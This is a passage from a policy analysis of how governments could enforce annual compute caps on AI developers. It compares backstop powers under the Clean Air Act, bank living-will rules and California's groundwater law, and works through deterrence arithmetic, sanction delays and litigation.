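A regulator could go too far by prescribing job labels, software and report layouts. The plan would then in effect become a technology standard that the developer could not adapt. Coglianese and Lazer describe a compromise in food regulation, where the binding rules are general and a separate guide sets out methods that the regulator is likely to accept. Firms may use other methods if they can show that these work equally well. For compute, the cap and the counting rules would have to be binding, while advice on labelling jobs could go in the guide.

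The response to an exceeded limit needs the most thought, because a developer cannot give back compute it has already used. When a meat plant exceeds one of its limits, it has to find the cause, prevent a repeat and keep any contaminated meat off the market. A developer could likewise stop new runs before it reached the cap, as in the table, and subtract any excess from the next year's allowance. The plan should also specify what will happen to a model trained with the excess compute. If the developer may still release the model, it could decide that exceeding the cap is worth a smaller allowance the next year.

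## Backstop powers and what makes them credible

Following a compute plan could cost a developer billions of dollars a year, so a reluctant developer will comply only if the consequences of defying the plan are worse. In a layered regime, the state gets that leverage from the backstop, its power to step in when a plan fails. The power has little effect if developers doubt that the state will ever use it, and the history of similar powers gives them some reason to doubt it.

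### What counts as a backstop

When a plan is missing or inadequate, the government can impose its own rules. EPA may do this when a US state has no adequate clean air plan, and California may do it for an overused groundwater basin. The government can also restrict the regulated party until there is a better plan, as US bank regulators may do. Both powers lapse once the plan is fixed.

A fine for past conduct does not effectively limit compute if a developer can exceed its cap, pay the fine, and exceed the cap again the next year. A daily fine that runs until the developer files an adequate plan comes closer to a backstop, because the developer can't end it with a single payment.

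A government can use an emergency power when there is danger, whatever the state of the developer's plan. The kind of emergency order in some federal AI proposals could let a government shut down a model that was attacking a power grid, even if its developer had followed an approved plan exactly. But a late plan is not an emergency, so the same order would be of little use against a developer whose plan was six months late.

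Some AI proposals also use "backstop" for a second technical limit, such as a chip that stops after a set number of operations if the developer's software controls fail. A compute plan could include such a device, but the device gives the state no way to respond if the developer never files a plan.

### Escalation and penalty defaults

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew a regulator's responses to a breach as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which is cheap and is enough for most firms. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when firms know how severe the final sanction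 is, so a regulator that can credibly impose a severe one can be gentle most of the time.

An enforcement pyramid can be too slow for compute limits. If a regulator allowed 60 days at each of five steps, it would need 300 days to reach the end. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s takes about 100 days, so the developer could finish its model while the regulator was still on the second step. In such cases, the regulator would need the power to start at a higher step, for example by ordering the developer to stop the run during an investigation.

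A penalty default applies a harsh rule from the start. Ayres and Robert Gertner used the idea in contract law to explain why courts sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that one side dislikes. In their main example, an English case of 1854, a miller sued a carrier over a late crankshaft but could not recover the profits he lost while waiting, because the carrier had not known how much depended on the delivery. The rule is hard on millers, but it gives them a reason to tell the carrier about such risks in advance, so that the carrier can take more care or charge more.

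*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applied the idea to regulators. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that governs a firm unless it wins approval for an alternative, which requires the firm to disclose what it knows. One of the paper's examples is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that makes businesses warn everyone they expose to certain toxic chemicals unless they can prove that the risk is insignificant. A factory can rarely be sure that its warnings have reached everyone or that it could prove its case in court. But if the state sets a numerical safe level for a chemical, a factory that stays below it doesn't have to warn anyone. Companies therefore had a reason to help the state set these levels, and the state set nearly 300 of them.

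The same device could help an overseer tell a developer's research apart from its work for customers. A law could count all of a developer's compute as research except what the developer proves it used for customers. A developer with weak records would then lose part of its allowance. Auditors would still have to check for fake customers.

A harsh default does little if nobody enforces it. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm listed animals, including by destroying habitat they need, but since 1982 it has allowed some harm under a government-approved conservation plan. For years hardly anyone applied, because the plans were expensive and the government enforced the ban so patchily that landowners could often go ahead quietly without one. Landowners faced a new threat of enforcement in the 1990s, when the Interior Department listed the California gnatcatcher, a songbird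 that lived on land where developers wanted to build across much of southern California. Developers and local officials then negotiated regional plans that set aside thousands of acres for wildlife, and by September 2001 landowners and officials across the country had agreed on more than 360 conservation plans.

Some of the Californian landowners thought the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two can be hard to tell apart. An AI company would have a similar complaint if a regulator could choose how harsh to make the default limit, which applies when a developer has no plan. A legislature could avoid this by writing the default into the law. The default would have to be stricter than an adequate plan, since a developer would not file a plan if its cap were 2 × 10^27 FLOP with one and 3 × 10^27 without.

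### When a threat outweighs the cost of complying

It helps to split the expected penalty in Coglianese and Lazer's model into the parts that a legislature can change. A developer that cares only about money complies when

C < p × (F + V × t)

where C is the cost of complying, p the chance that the state enforces the law, F the fine, V the value the developer loses per day of suspension, and t the length of the suspension in days.

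Suppose the developer with 800,000 chips earns $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53, equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. Even a $1 billion fine equals about nine days. A 30-day suspension of all its services would cost it $3.3 billion in revenue. Its net loss would be somewhat smaller because it would use less electricity, but it would still pay for its chips and staff, and some customers might never come back.

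Under the earlier cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, this developer would leave compute worth about $5 billion a year unused. If the chance of enforcement is 50% and there is no fine, a suspension has to last 91 days before the two sides balance:

0.5 × $110 million × 91 ≈ $5 billion.

If the chance is only 10%, the suspension has to last about 15 months.

Economists usually prefer fines to sanctions that destroy something of value. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) trace this view to the economist Gary Becker, who compared fines with prison. A fine costs society less, but prison may be the best remaining option if the offender has too little money or the law caps the fine too low. A suspension, like prison, destroys value, because customers lose a service and nobody gains what the developer loses. A $1 million cap on fines is low enough to justify a suspension, although a legislature could raise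 the cap instead.

If the legislature made t very large, p would fall. Hospitals, companies and government offices may rely on the developer's models, and a regulator that switched the models off for a year would harm them all. The developer can therefore expect the regulator to hesitate. The chances in the table are invented.

| Response | Loss if the state uses it | Chance of use | Expected loss |
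|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | 90% | $0.9 million |
| 30-day suspension | $3.3 billion | 50% | $1.6 billion |
| One-year suspension | $40 billion | 2% | $0.8 billion |

On these numbers, the year-long suspension deters half as much as the 30-day one, and every response in the table falls far short of the $5 billion cost of compliance. A suspension that lasts until the developer complies would work better. Complying costs the developer about $14 million a day, while being suspended costs $110 million a day, so a suspended developer has a strong reason to comply quickly. The government would also be more willing to impose a suspension that it expected to be short. It could even avoid disrupting customers by suspending only training and research. The developer spends about $20 million a day on compute for that work, so losing all of it would still cost more than complying.

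However, an open-ended suspension gives the developer a reason to wait until the state acts. If the state takes two years to suspend all services and then 30 days to approve a new plan, the developer saves $10 billion by waiting and loses $3.3 billion from the suspension. Even if the state was certain to act eventually, it would have to do so within about eight months to make waiting unprofitable.

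Real firms follow this arithmetic only loosely. Calel et al. (2023) studied compliance under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, and found that the probability and severity of fines explained just a tenth of the variation in compliance rates. Naming and shaming offenders also had little visible effect. Many firms presumably obey the law out of habit or because they think they should. The inequality is therefore a poor guide to how an average developer would behave, but the backstop exists for the least cooperative one. Even for that developer, the inequality is incomplete, because a developer can itself lower p by hiding its breaches well. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of research on enforcement, lists firms' efforts at evasion among the difficulties that regulators face.

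### Federal plans under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act has relied on a backstop since 1970. EPA sets limits for six pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them, which lets it decide how much each source has to cut. States originally had nine months to file their plans and EPA had four months to approve them, according to *Urban Air Quality Litigation Under the Clean Air Act* (2011). States now have three to five years to file, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Has Reduced Its Backlog of State Implementation Plans* (2021). EPA then has up to six months to check that the plan is complete and another 12 to approve or disapprove it, in whole or in part. It can also approve a flawed plan on condition that the state repairs it within a year, and if the state doesn't, the approval becomes a disapproval.

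When a state files no plan or EPA disapproves the one it filed, EPA's formal finding sets several deadlines. After 18 months, any company that wants to build or expand a large plant in the affected area must secure two tonnes of pollution cuts for every tonne it will add. Six months later, under a federal regulation in the eCFR, the state faces restrictions on its federal highway money unless it has corrected the problem. EPA also has two years from its finding to issue a federal plan. If a state has an approved plan but fails to carry it out, EPA can set the same deadlines for sanctions and can already enforce the state's plan, but it doesn't have to write its own.

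The Federal Highway Administration's *Clean Air Act Sanctions* calls these sanctions automatic, but they are automatic only after EPA has made its finding. In August 2022, EPA found that 15 states had filed no plan for reducing haze in national parks, which started the two-year clock for a federal plan. Four environmental groups had sued the agency four months earlier for failing to notify the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Tells 15 States They Missed Air Pollution Plan Deadline*. Until EPA sent those notices, a state that missed the filing deadline was no closer to a federal plan.

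Sanction clocks do seem to prompt action once they are running. EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists 30 open cases as of 22 May 2026. Sanctions applied in seven, clocks were running in three, and EPA had paused the sanctions in 20. In six of those 20, the air had come to meet the standard. In the other 14, EPA had provisionally accepted the state's correction, and 11 of these pauses came within three weeks of the date a sanction was due. EPA paused one set of sanctions for the Denver area 20 days before the first would have begun, and one for California's Mojave Desert a week before the highway sanction. The dates don't show whether states rushed to correct their plans or EPA rushed to accept the corrections so that it could avoid imposing sanctions, and the list leaves out closed cases.

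Sanctions can also fail to make a state comply. In 2020 EPA rejected Arizona's plan for sulphur dioxide around a smelter in Hayden. Both sanctions have applied there since December 2022, and the case was still open in May 2026. The sanctions may be too weak. The two-for-one rule, for instance, matters only if somebody wants to build or expand a large plant nearby.

EPA has been most reluctant to use its last resort, the federal plan. Van Roekel's *Making Every Drop Count*, a student essay that won a California water-law prize in 2021, explains that Congress meant the federal plan mainly as a threat and gave little thought to how EPA would write one. After the Act passed, environmental groups won lawsuits to force EPA and the states to act, and the head of EPA publicly opposed one of the agency's own plans. In 1977 Congress extended the deadlines and removed some of EPA's options. After another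 court defeat in 1989, EPA's head again criticised the process, and Congress extended the deadlines again in 1990. A state that held out could therefore reasonably expect Congress to intervene before EPA took over.

Van Roekel calls full federal plans rare but gives no count. Partial ones, which replace only the defective part of a state's plan, became easier after Congress confirmed in 1990 that EPA could write them. Some states welcomed federal plans. Southern California's air agency backed a lawsuit that would have led to one, because it could not meet its target without measures that only EPA controlled.

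Federal plans tend to come late because the steps before them do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty* finds that EPA missed 84% of its Clean Air Act deadlines, by 4.3 years on average, and reviewed state plans 1.9 years late. The institute campaigns against federal regulation, but EPA's own watchdog also found that, at the start of 2021, about 39% of the 903 state filings before the agency had waited longer than the law allows. States filed 51% of the required parts of their plans at least six months after the deadline. Neither source measures the delay for federal plans separately, but the two-year period for a federal plan starts only after EPA has disapproved the state's plan or found it missing, so a late decision delays the federal plan too.

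Karkkainen still considers the arrangement at least a moderate success. Most states did little about air pollution before the federal government intervened, and the vast majority now run plans that EPA has approved. Emissions of the six pollutants fell by an average of 78% between 1970 and 2020, according to Van Roekel, although federal rules for cars caused part of the drop. In 2020, 35 states still exceeded the limit for at least one pollutant. Van Roekel quotes descriptions of the federal plan as a "regulatory nuclear bomb" and of EPA as a "paper tiger". Full federal plans are rare, which is consistent with both descriptions. States might avoid them by writing good plans, or EPA might accept poor plans to avoid the work of writing its own. The repeated extensions and long delays suggest that both happened.

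### Living wills for large banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. A bank faces consequences only if both agencies find that its plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, so either agency can block those consequences by not agreeing.

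In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly rejected the resolution plans of five banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JP Morgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They told each bank what it had to fix by 1 October. Four did so, but Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies. The other two concerned its complex set of legal entities and the services they shared. Starting on 13 December, the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying any non-bank company (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016).

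The agencies also said that if Wells Fargo had not corrected the plan by 31 March 2017, they would freeze its non-bank and broker-dealer business at its September 2016 size. If it had still not done so within two years, they could make it sell parts of the company. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Feds slap restrictions on Wells Fargo after finding bank unprepared* (2016), the bank said it was disappointed but expected to satisfy the agencies in March. It did, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

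The restrictions on Wells Fargo lasted 132 days and only stopped it from expanding in certain directions, while its customers could carry on as before. This made the restrictions easy to use, which matters more for credibility than their severity. It is less clear how much they achieved, because four banks fixed their plans before the agencies had restricted anyone, and Wells Fargo might have finished its repairs by March anyway. The threat of a freeze and a forced sale probably mattered more than the first restrictions.

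That threat depended on Dodd-Frank's survival. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and had promised to dismantle much of the law, so Wells Fargo could have tried to hold out until Congress weakened it. But the next step was only three and a half months away, which left little time for a repeal.

Unlike EPA, the bank regulators have no duty to write a plan for a bank that fails to produce a good one, so their staff need to be able to judge a living will but not to write one. If a bank never complied, the regulators could make it smaller, but it would still have no adequate plan. They also can't be sure that an approved plan works until a large bank goes bankrupt. A compute regulator would learn much sooner whether a developer was staying below its cap.

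### Making a compute backstop credible

The developer in the example gains from waiting if the state takes longer than about eight months to act. The bank regulators took that long to go from rejection to restrictions, but the first sanction under the Clean Air Act comes after 18 months. If everyone used all the time the Act allows, a federal plan would arrive about six and a half years after a new air pollution standard: three years for the state to write its plan, 18 months for EPA to review it and two years for EPA to replace it. If the compute in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would grow about 8,000-fold in that time.

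A compute law therefore needs a shorter time limit that starts automatically. If a developer files no plan, the time limit could run from the filing deadline, since no formal finding is needed to show that a plan is missing. Rejecting an inadequate plan takes judgement, so the law would also have to set a deadline for the regulator and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Karkkainen notes that some permit laws treat an agency's silence as approval. Under that rule, an understaffed regulator would soon approve every plan by default, but treating silence as rejection would let a hostile government freeze a company's research by ignoring its plan. A compromise would be to hold the developer to its previous year's limit until the regulator decides.

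The best evidence that automatic consequences work comes from hazardous waste regulation. In 1984 Congress lost patience with EPA, which had failed for a decade to write standards for treating such waste, and set dates from which dumping each type would be illegal unless it met an EPA treatment standard. According to Karkkainen, EPA then met every deadline. Waste companies had a strong reason to help, because without the standards they would have had nowhere to put the waste. The ban would have taken effect without further decision, whereas a federal air plan does not exist until EPA writes it. A compute law could similarly set a date from which training runs above a certain size would be illegal without an approved plan.

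Automatic rules also punish trivial mistakes, such as a missing signature on an otherwise good plan. The regulator therefore needs some way to pause sanctions, as EPA does when a state has nearly fixed a problem. But it can also use pauses to avoid a fight. EPA first deferred sanctions for one fee programme around Sacramento in 2011, and parts of that case were still open 15 years later. Pauses would be harder to abuse if they expired after 60 days unless the regulator published reasons for renewing them.

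Intermediate steps give the regulator options between sending a letter and ordering a shutdown. It could start as the bank regulators did, by blocking growth, and forbid a developer to add chips to its research clusters. It could also adapt the partial federal plan. If a developer's plan counted its compute properly but had a poor method for identifying customers, the regulator could write the customer identification section itself and leave the rest alone.

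Writing even part of a plan takes expertise. EPA lacked the money, staff and local knowledge to take over from many states at once, and the states knew it. Law professor Dave Owen interviewed officials, lawyers and planners about similar arrangements between state and local governments in Oregon, Florida and California. The interviewees liked the model but saw no savings for the state, which had to invest heavily in local bodies and do some of the technical work for them. AI developers need no such help, but a regulator would still have to understand their plans well enough to reject one. No agency could schedule the computing jobs on 800,000 chips, so the regulator would need a simpler fallback, such as a ban on large runs, that its inspectors could check.

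Lawsuits can undermine a government backstop if sanctions wait for the outcome. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, lawsuits or questions that would set a national precedent were holding up about 46% of the overdue parts of state air plans in February 2021. Disputes over which court should hear a case can take months. When EPA (2024) defended its disapproval of Kentucky's plan, it devoted about the first 20 pages of its argument to why the case belonged in a court in Washington. A compute law could reduce this delay by naming one court to hear challenges and giving it a deadline.

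Clear statutory wording would also help. Van Roekel finds that judges have usually accepted EPA's technical judgements, including a pollution model that could be wrong by 150%, but have overruled the agency when it strayed from the statute. Vague wording has become riskier for regulators since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If the law stated the cap and the counting rules, a developer would have less to dispute.

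The most important choice is whether the fallback applies while the developer challenges it in court. If it doesn't, each year of litigation saves the developer in the example $5 billion, far more than its legal fees, so it would sue even with a weak case. But if the fallback applies during the case, a developer that eventually wins may have lost months of research that a court can't restore. A judge could reduce that injustice by hearing the strongest objections within a few weeks and lifting the fallback early if the regulator had made an obvious mistake.

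## California's groundwater law, where plans are backed by state takeover

California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 (SGMA) requires local bodies to plan how they will stop overusing their groundwater and lets the state take over where they fail. The State Water Board, which holds this power, calls itself the "backstop" in its publication *The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act*. The board first used the power in April 2024, and local farmers sued the next month.

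### From voluntary plans to mandatory ones

Groundwater provides up to 40% of California's water in an ordinary year and up to 60% in a dry one. The state has required permits for taking water from rivers since 1914, but for a century it left groundwater to local control. In the early 1990s, the legislature invited local agencies to write groundwater plans. The number of basins (separate underground reservoirs) with a plan rose from 28 in 1990 to 71 in 2002 (Dennis, Blomquist and colleagues, 2020, *Path Dependence, Evolution of a Mandate and the Road to Statewide Sustainable*), but many agencies never carried out their plans. In 2002 the legislature made some state funding conditional on a plan with clear objectives and monitoring, and by 2014 another 90 basins had begun planning.

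Over the same period, water levels in most of the state fell to record lows. Ten more basins had become critically overdrafted since 1980, meaning users were pumping out far more water than was naturally replenished. Drought caused part of this decline, so it doesn't prove that voluntary planning failed, but it does show that the number of plans was a poor guide to the amount of water.

### From local plan to state takeover

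SGMA covers more than 100 basins and requires each to avoid six "undesirable results": falling water levels, shrinking storage, seawater intrusion, worse water quality, sinking land and depleted streams. These count only where they are "significant and unreasonable". Critically overdrafted basins have until 2040 to comply, and the others have until 2042.

Cities, counties and water districts had until June 2017 to form groundwater sustainability agencies, alone or together. The county became responsible by default for any area nobody claimed. The agencies' plans were due by the end of January 2020 in critically overdrafted basins and two years later elsewhere.

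For each undesirable result, a plan has to set a minimum threshold (the point at which conditions become unacceptable), a measurable objective, and a milestone for every five years. Suppose the water in a well stands 200 feet below the ground and is falling. The local agency might set the minimum threshold at 260 feet and the measurable objective at 230 feet by 2040. The water could then fall another 30 feet even if the agency met that objective.

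The state's Department of Water Resources has two years to evaluate a plan, according to Legal 500's *California Court Of Appeal Defers SGMA Sustainability Challenges To DWR Review* (2026). The department can approve a plan and still require changes, as it did in the Vina basin, where it took 18 months to approve the plan and attached six corrective actions. If a plan is incomplete, the local agencies get 180 days to repair it. If the repair falls short, the department finds the plan inadequate and refers the basin to the State Water Resources Control Board.

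The board then has two steps available, which the State Water Board's *What is State Intervention?* sets out. After a public hearing, it can put the basin on probation. The local agencies keep their powers, but most people who pump groundwater must report their pumping to the board and pay it fees. The board can also make them install meters. Households that pump no more than two acre-feet a year are usually exempt. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot and is about 1.2 million litres.)

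If the local agencies have not corrected the plan after at least a year, the board can hold another hearing and adopt an interim plan. This plan contains the board's own corrective actions, timetable and monitoring. The board manages the basin under the interim plan until the local agencies can show they are ready to take over again.

SGMA's backstop covers all three ways a layered regime can fail, because the state can also intervene when local agencies have an adequate plan but do not carry it out. Agencies must file annual reports and update their plans every five years, which helps the state notice such failures. The weakness, as with federal air plans, is that no interim plan exists until the board writes one. In October 2026 the same board took a different approach to the rivers that feed the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta. Water agencies there can either agree to give up some water and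 restore habitats or fall under mandatory flow rules that the board has already written, as myMotherLode's *Has the Trump administration doomed Newsom's water plan?* explains.

### Approvals, rewrites and probation

By one count in June 2024, 71 basins had approved plans, 13 had incomplete plans and 6 had inadequate ones. *SGMA* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the department rejected the plans for those six basins on 2 March 2023 and added a seventh basin, Pleasant Valley, in February 2025.

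Four of the seven basins (Chowchilla, Kaweah, Kern County and Delta-Mendota) avoided probation by rewriting their plans. The State Water Board's *Water Board LegCon SGMA Update* (2026) mentions dozens of technical and policy meetings per basin. According to the board's *Kern County Subbasin avoids probation under SGMA and returns to DWR oversight*, agencies satisfied the board by setting thresholds that better protected household wells and by promising emergency drinking water and replacement wells for people whose wells ran dry.

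These are substantial improvements, and the agencies made them while the board was considering probation. But the board returned the four basins to the department without approving their plans. The department must review the new versions and could reject them again, according to the State Water Board's *Groundwater Basins*. The process was also slow. Delta-Mendota remained with the board until 2026, about three years after the department rejected its plan and six years after the original deadline.

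The board put its first basin, Tulare Lake, on probation in April 2024 and neighbouring Tule in September. Both were still on probation in late 2026, and Pleasant Valley was still under evaluation. Tulare Lake's history shows how long each step can take.

| Date | Event in the Tulare Lake basin |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | Deadline for the local plan |
| 2 March 2023 | The department finds the plan inadequate |
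| 16 April 2024 | The board puts the basin on probation |
| 13 September 2024 | A county judge blocks the probation |
| 29 October 2025 | An appeal court reverses the judge's order |
| 1 May 2026 | First pumping reports to the state are due |
| 12 August 2026 | A county judge blocks the probation for two of the five local agencies |
| 6–7 October 2026 | Lawyers argue the main case |

### The Tulare Lake lawsuit

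The Kings County Farm Bureau, which represents local farmers, brought the lawsuit. Its director said it was challenging how the board had used its authority, not SGMA itself, according to AgNet West's *Kings County Farm Bureau Takes on State Water Board Over Groundwater Rights*. The judge who blocked the probation in 2024 found that the board's actions "have not been transparent". She also ruled that the board had not shown how a delay would cause specific harm to the public, as Maven's Notebook (2024) reported.

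The appeal court disagreed and also threw out much of the Farm Bureau's case. The California Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026 (Solis, 2026, *State supreme court declines to hear groundwater case out of Kings County*). The board could therefore enforce the probation across the basin while the case continued, but the first order had already delayed enforcement by more than 13 months.

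The remaining dispute is partly about collective punishment. SGMA's "good actor" clause lets the board exempt a local agency that complies with the law even if its neighbours do not. Two of the five agencies in the basin, Tri-County and Southwest Kings, asked for this exemption and the board refused. According to SJV Water's *Kings County judge considering whether to advance groundwater lawsuit* (2026), the Farm Bureau's lawyer said the board had lumped all five agencies together instead of judging each one, and the state's lawyer said the two had not supplied enough monitoring data. In August a judge blocked the probation in those two areas until the case ends. *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Judge Robert Burns heard the main arguments in October and gave no date for his decision.

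The lawsuit also delayed fixes to the plan. The board's staff cited it as the reason for declining to meet local water managers from mid-2024 until January 2026. A regulator that wants a better plan should probably keep talking to the people writing it, even while the two sides are in court.

But the farmers' fees kept accumulating. When pumping reports came due, they had to cover the period from 15 July 2024, including the months when the judge's order was in force. SJV Water puts the pumping fees owed in Kings County at $1.7 million for 2024 and $5.4 million for each later year. Retroactive fees make suing just to gain time less attractive. The Farm Bureau's lawyer called them unfair because the board had provided no oversight during much of that period. The fees also can't put back the water that farmers pumped while they waited.

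### What has happened to the water

The state estimates that Tule and Tulare Lake together lost about 213,000 acre-feet of groundwater in 2025, roughly 45% of what the city of Los Angeles uses in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For the first time, California growers have to say how much groundwater* (2026). Since 2015 the ground has sunk by more than six feet in parts of Tulare Lake and more than seven in part of Tule. The backstop went furthest in these two basins, and they were still losing water more than a year after probation began. They are among the worst in the state, so they are not a fair sample of SGMA's results.

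Conditions statewide are somewhat better. A 2025 update of the department's main groundwater report, summarised in Mondaq's *DWR Releases Bulletin 118*, finds signs that groundwater levels are improving, though sinking land remains a significant problem. It credits SGMA with more than 1,500 local projects and other measures. That count reflects how active agencies have been, not how much water they saved. Groundwater levels also rise after wet winters, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that SGMA caused it.

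There is some evidence that pumping has fallen in particular places. Farmers in the Tule area have left some fields unplanted to comply with local limits, according to the Los Angeles Times. In East Turlock, the local agency beat its 2025 pumping target, though farmers there still face a 40% cut over 16 years, according to Save US Farms' *East Turlock Farmers Are Cutting Groundwater Use Under SGMA* (2026). The agency adopted that target in its own plan, so beating it is weaker evidence than a measured recovery of the basin would be.

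Probation itself is unlikely to reduce pumping much. The fees are $300 per well and $20 per acre-foot, so a farmer who pumps 1,000 acre-feet from two wells owes $20,600. The state sets the fees to recover the cost of its oversight, and they do not rise as a basin gets worse. The stronger threat is the interim plan, which could restrict pumping directly. In August 2026, more than two years after the probation began, the State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026) still said the board "may" develop one.

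Probation gave the state better information. More than 2,000 landowners had to report their pumping by 1 May 2026, many for the first time, and anyone who pumps more than 500 acre-feet a year has to use a meter. The next reports are due on 1 February 2027. The board lets farmers who had no meter estimate their pumping from electricity bills or satellite data. If someone files nothing, the board can investigate at that person's expense after 60 days' notice.

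### Local control and lenient targets

SGMA relies heavily on local agencies' wish to stay in charge. Dennis and colleagues describe local management of groundwater as something of a mantra in California, and the threat of losing control pushes agencies that distrust one another to cooperate. *Concurrent Governance Processes of California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act* (Milman and Kiparsky, 2020) draws on the work of the law professor Dave Owen to compare SGMA with cooperative federalism, the arrangement behind the Clean Air Act.

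The threat of state takeover works less well if agencies expect the state to target someone else. Milman and Kiparsky explain that many agencies knew the state had few staff and expected it to concentrate on the basins with the most acute problems. An agency could then conclude that its plan only had to be better than the worst ones. In the June 2024 count, the department had found the plans for only 6 of 90 basins inadequate. That result fits this account, but it would also fit if most agencies had written good plans. Checking the approved plans against what happens to the groundwater would help show which explanation is right.

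Agencies also differ greatly in their ability to plan. Some have engineers, large budgets and years of experience, while others have little of any of these. Milman and Kiparsky expected this to hold back some willing agencies despite state grants and technical help. A harsher sanction cannot fix a plan that is poor because the agency cannot afford to study its basin.

Coordination is difficult because the boundaries of local agencies rarely match those of the basins. Agencies that share a basin must use the same data and assumptions, and their plans must add up to a sustainable total. Some had cooperated for years before SGMA, while others had a history of suing each other. Probation normally applies to a whole basin, which gives each agency a reason to press its neighbours to improve. It also penalises compliant farmers for the failures of neighbours they cannot control.

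The board has tried to limit this unfairness in Tule. Farmers under two local agencies there are exempt from reporting to the board and paying its fees as long as they follow local rules, according to Mondaq's *Details On Upcoming Reporting And Other Deadlines For Tulare Lake Subbasin* (2026). In April 2026 the board refused similar requests from eight other agencies. The refusals set off a debate about consistency, according to Nossaman's *Implementing California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA)* (2026).

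The most serious weakness is that the people bound by the targets help to set them. Local boards often consist of elected officials who answer to the farmers whose pumping they have to restrict, and SGMA lets them decide initially which effects are unreasonable. In the example of the well, a minimum threshold of 260 feet may look acceptable to a farm with wells 600 feet deep, but a household with a 240-foot well would run out of water before the basin reached it. The state board's demands for better protection of household wells suggest that some plans had this problem.

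The cost of excessive pumping can fall on outsiders. Pumping caused the ground to sink under 33 miles of the Friant-Kern Canal, and repairs to one ten-mile section have cost $326 million. Three irrigation districts made up most of the Eastern Tule groundwater agency and helped shape its policies. The canal's operator blamed those policies for a $90 million shortfall in repair funds, according to SJV Water's *Slew of lawsuits between Friant Water Authority and its own members settled* (2026). The parties settled in March 2026, so no court decided whether the operator was right. Under the settlement, the agency accepted new pumping penalties and agreed to give farmers no groundwater allocations for that water year.

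### How far compute resembles groundwater

Applying the groundwater researchers' findings to AI compute is an extrapolation. In both cases, users know more than the state about their own operations, each gains by using more, and the state can act if their plans fall short. But the cases differ in at least four ways that affect whether the design would work.

A groundwater basin has a rough physical limit because pumping cannot exceed inflow forever. In the Cuyama Valley, a court has put the safe yield at 20,370 acre-feet a year. Two companies alone pumped 22,720 acre-feet there in 2024, according to FreshPlaza's *California court proposes water relief for Cuyama Valley growers*. The companies can dispute the figure, but they cannot deny that a limit exists. An AI compute limit of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year has no comparable physical basis. A legislature would have to choose that number based on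 a judgement about risk, and developers could always argue for a higher one.

SGMA also leaves people to decide how much harm is unreasonable, which weakens the contrast. But overpumping dries up wells and makes canals sink, so its effects are visible even when farmers report nothing. It also eventually harms the farmers who do it. Exceeding a compute cap has no such visible effects, and it gives the developer a better model. A compute law would therefore depend more on chip records and auditors. Letting developers propose their own limits would also be risky, because local water agencies have set lenient limits even where their own areas suffer the damage.

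Groundwater agencies are public bodies whose boards answer to local voters, and outsiders can challenge their plans in court. An AI developer answers to its owners and would want to keep much of its plan secret, so public review would have to replace some of the scrutiny that a groundwater agency gets from its community.

In other respects, a developer is easier to regulate than a groundwater agency. The agency has to persuade or compel hundreds of farmers, whereas a developer's chief executive can order staff to stop a training run. Probation makes farmers pay for a plan they may have had no part in writing, while sanctions on a developer would fall on the company that wrote the plan, which makes them fairer and more effective. There are also so few developers to supervise that none could count on escaping scrutiny because others had worse plans.

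Taking over would be harder for a compute regulator, however. The water board can write pumping rules for a basin without running any farm, but a compute regulator would have to resort to a crude measure such as a ban on large training runs.

Groundwater is least useful as a model for governing compute when it comes to mobility. Farmers cannot move an aquifer and can hardly move an almond orchard. If they dislike their local agency's rules, they can sue, vote or sell the farm, but the buyer will face the same rules. A developer, by contrast, can rent chips in another state or country and run the same training code there. California can therefore regulate groundwater by drawing a boundary around each basin, but a compute regime would have to apply to the company wherever it uses chips. Even then, it could not be enforced against a foreign rival without help from that rival's government.

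SGMA gives basins 20 years to stop overusing water, so farmers can cut back gradually. East Turlock's 40% cut over 16 years averages about 3% a year. A cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would cut training and research compute by two-thirds for the developer in the earlier examples. A government worried about the next generation of models could not wait 16 years for the full cut.

SGMA's procedures would also be far too slow for compute. A full two-year review, 180 days for repairs and a year of probation add up to three and a half years, not counting the second review or the hearings. During the repair period alone, 29,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP with 80 days to spare. A compute regulator could cut much of this time. California had to review plans for dozens of basins with different rocks, rivers and crops, often with poor data. A compute regulator would have fewer plans and much better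 records, so each review might take only weeks.

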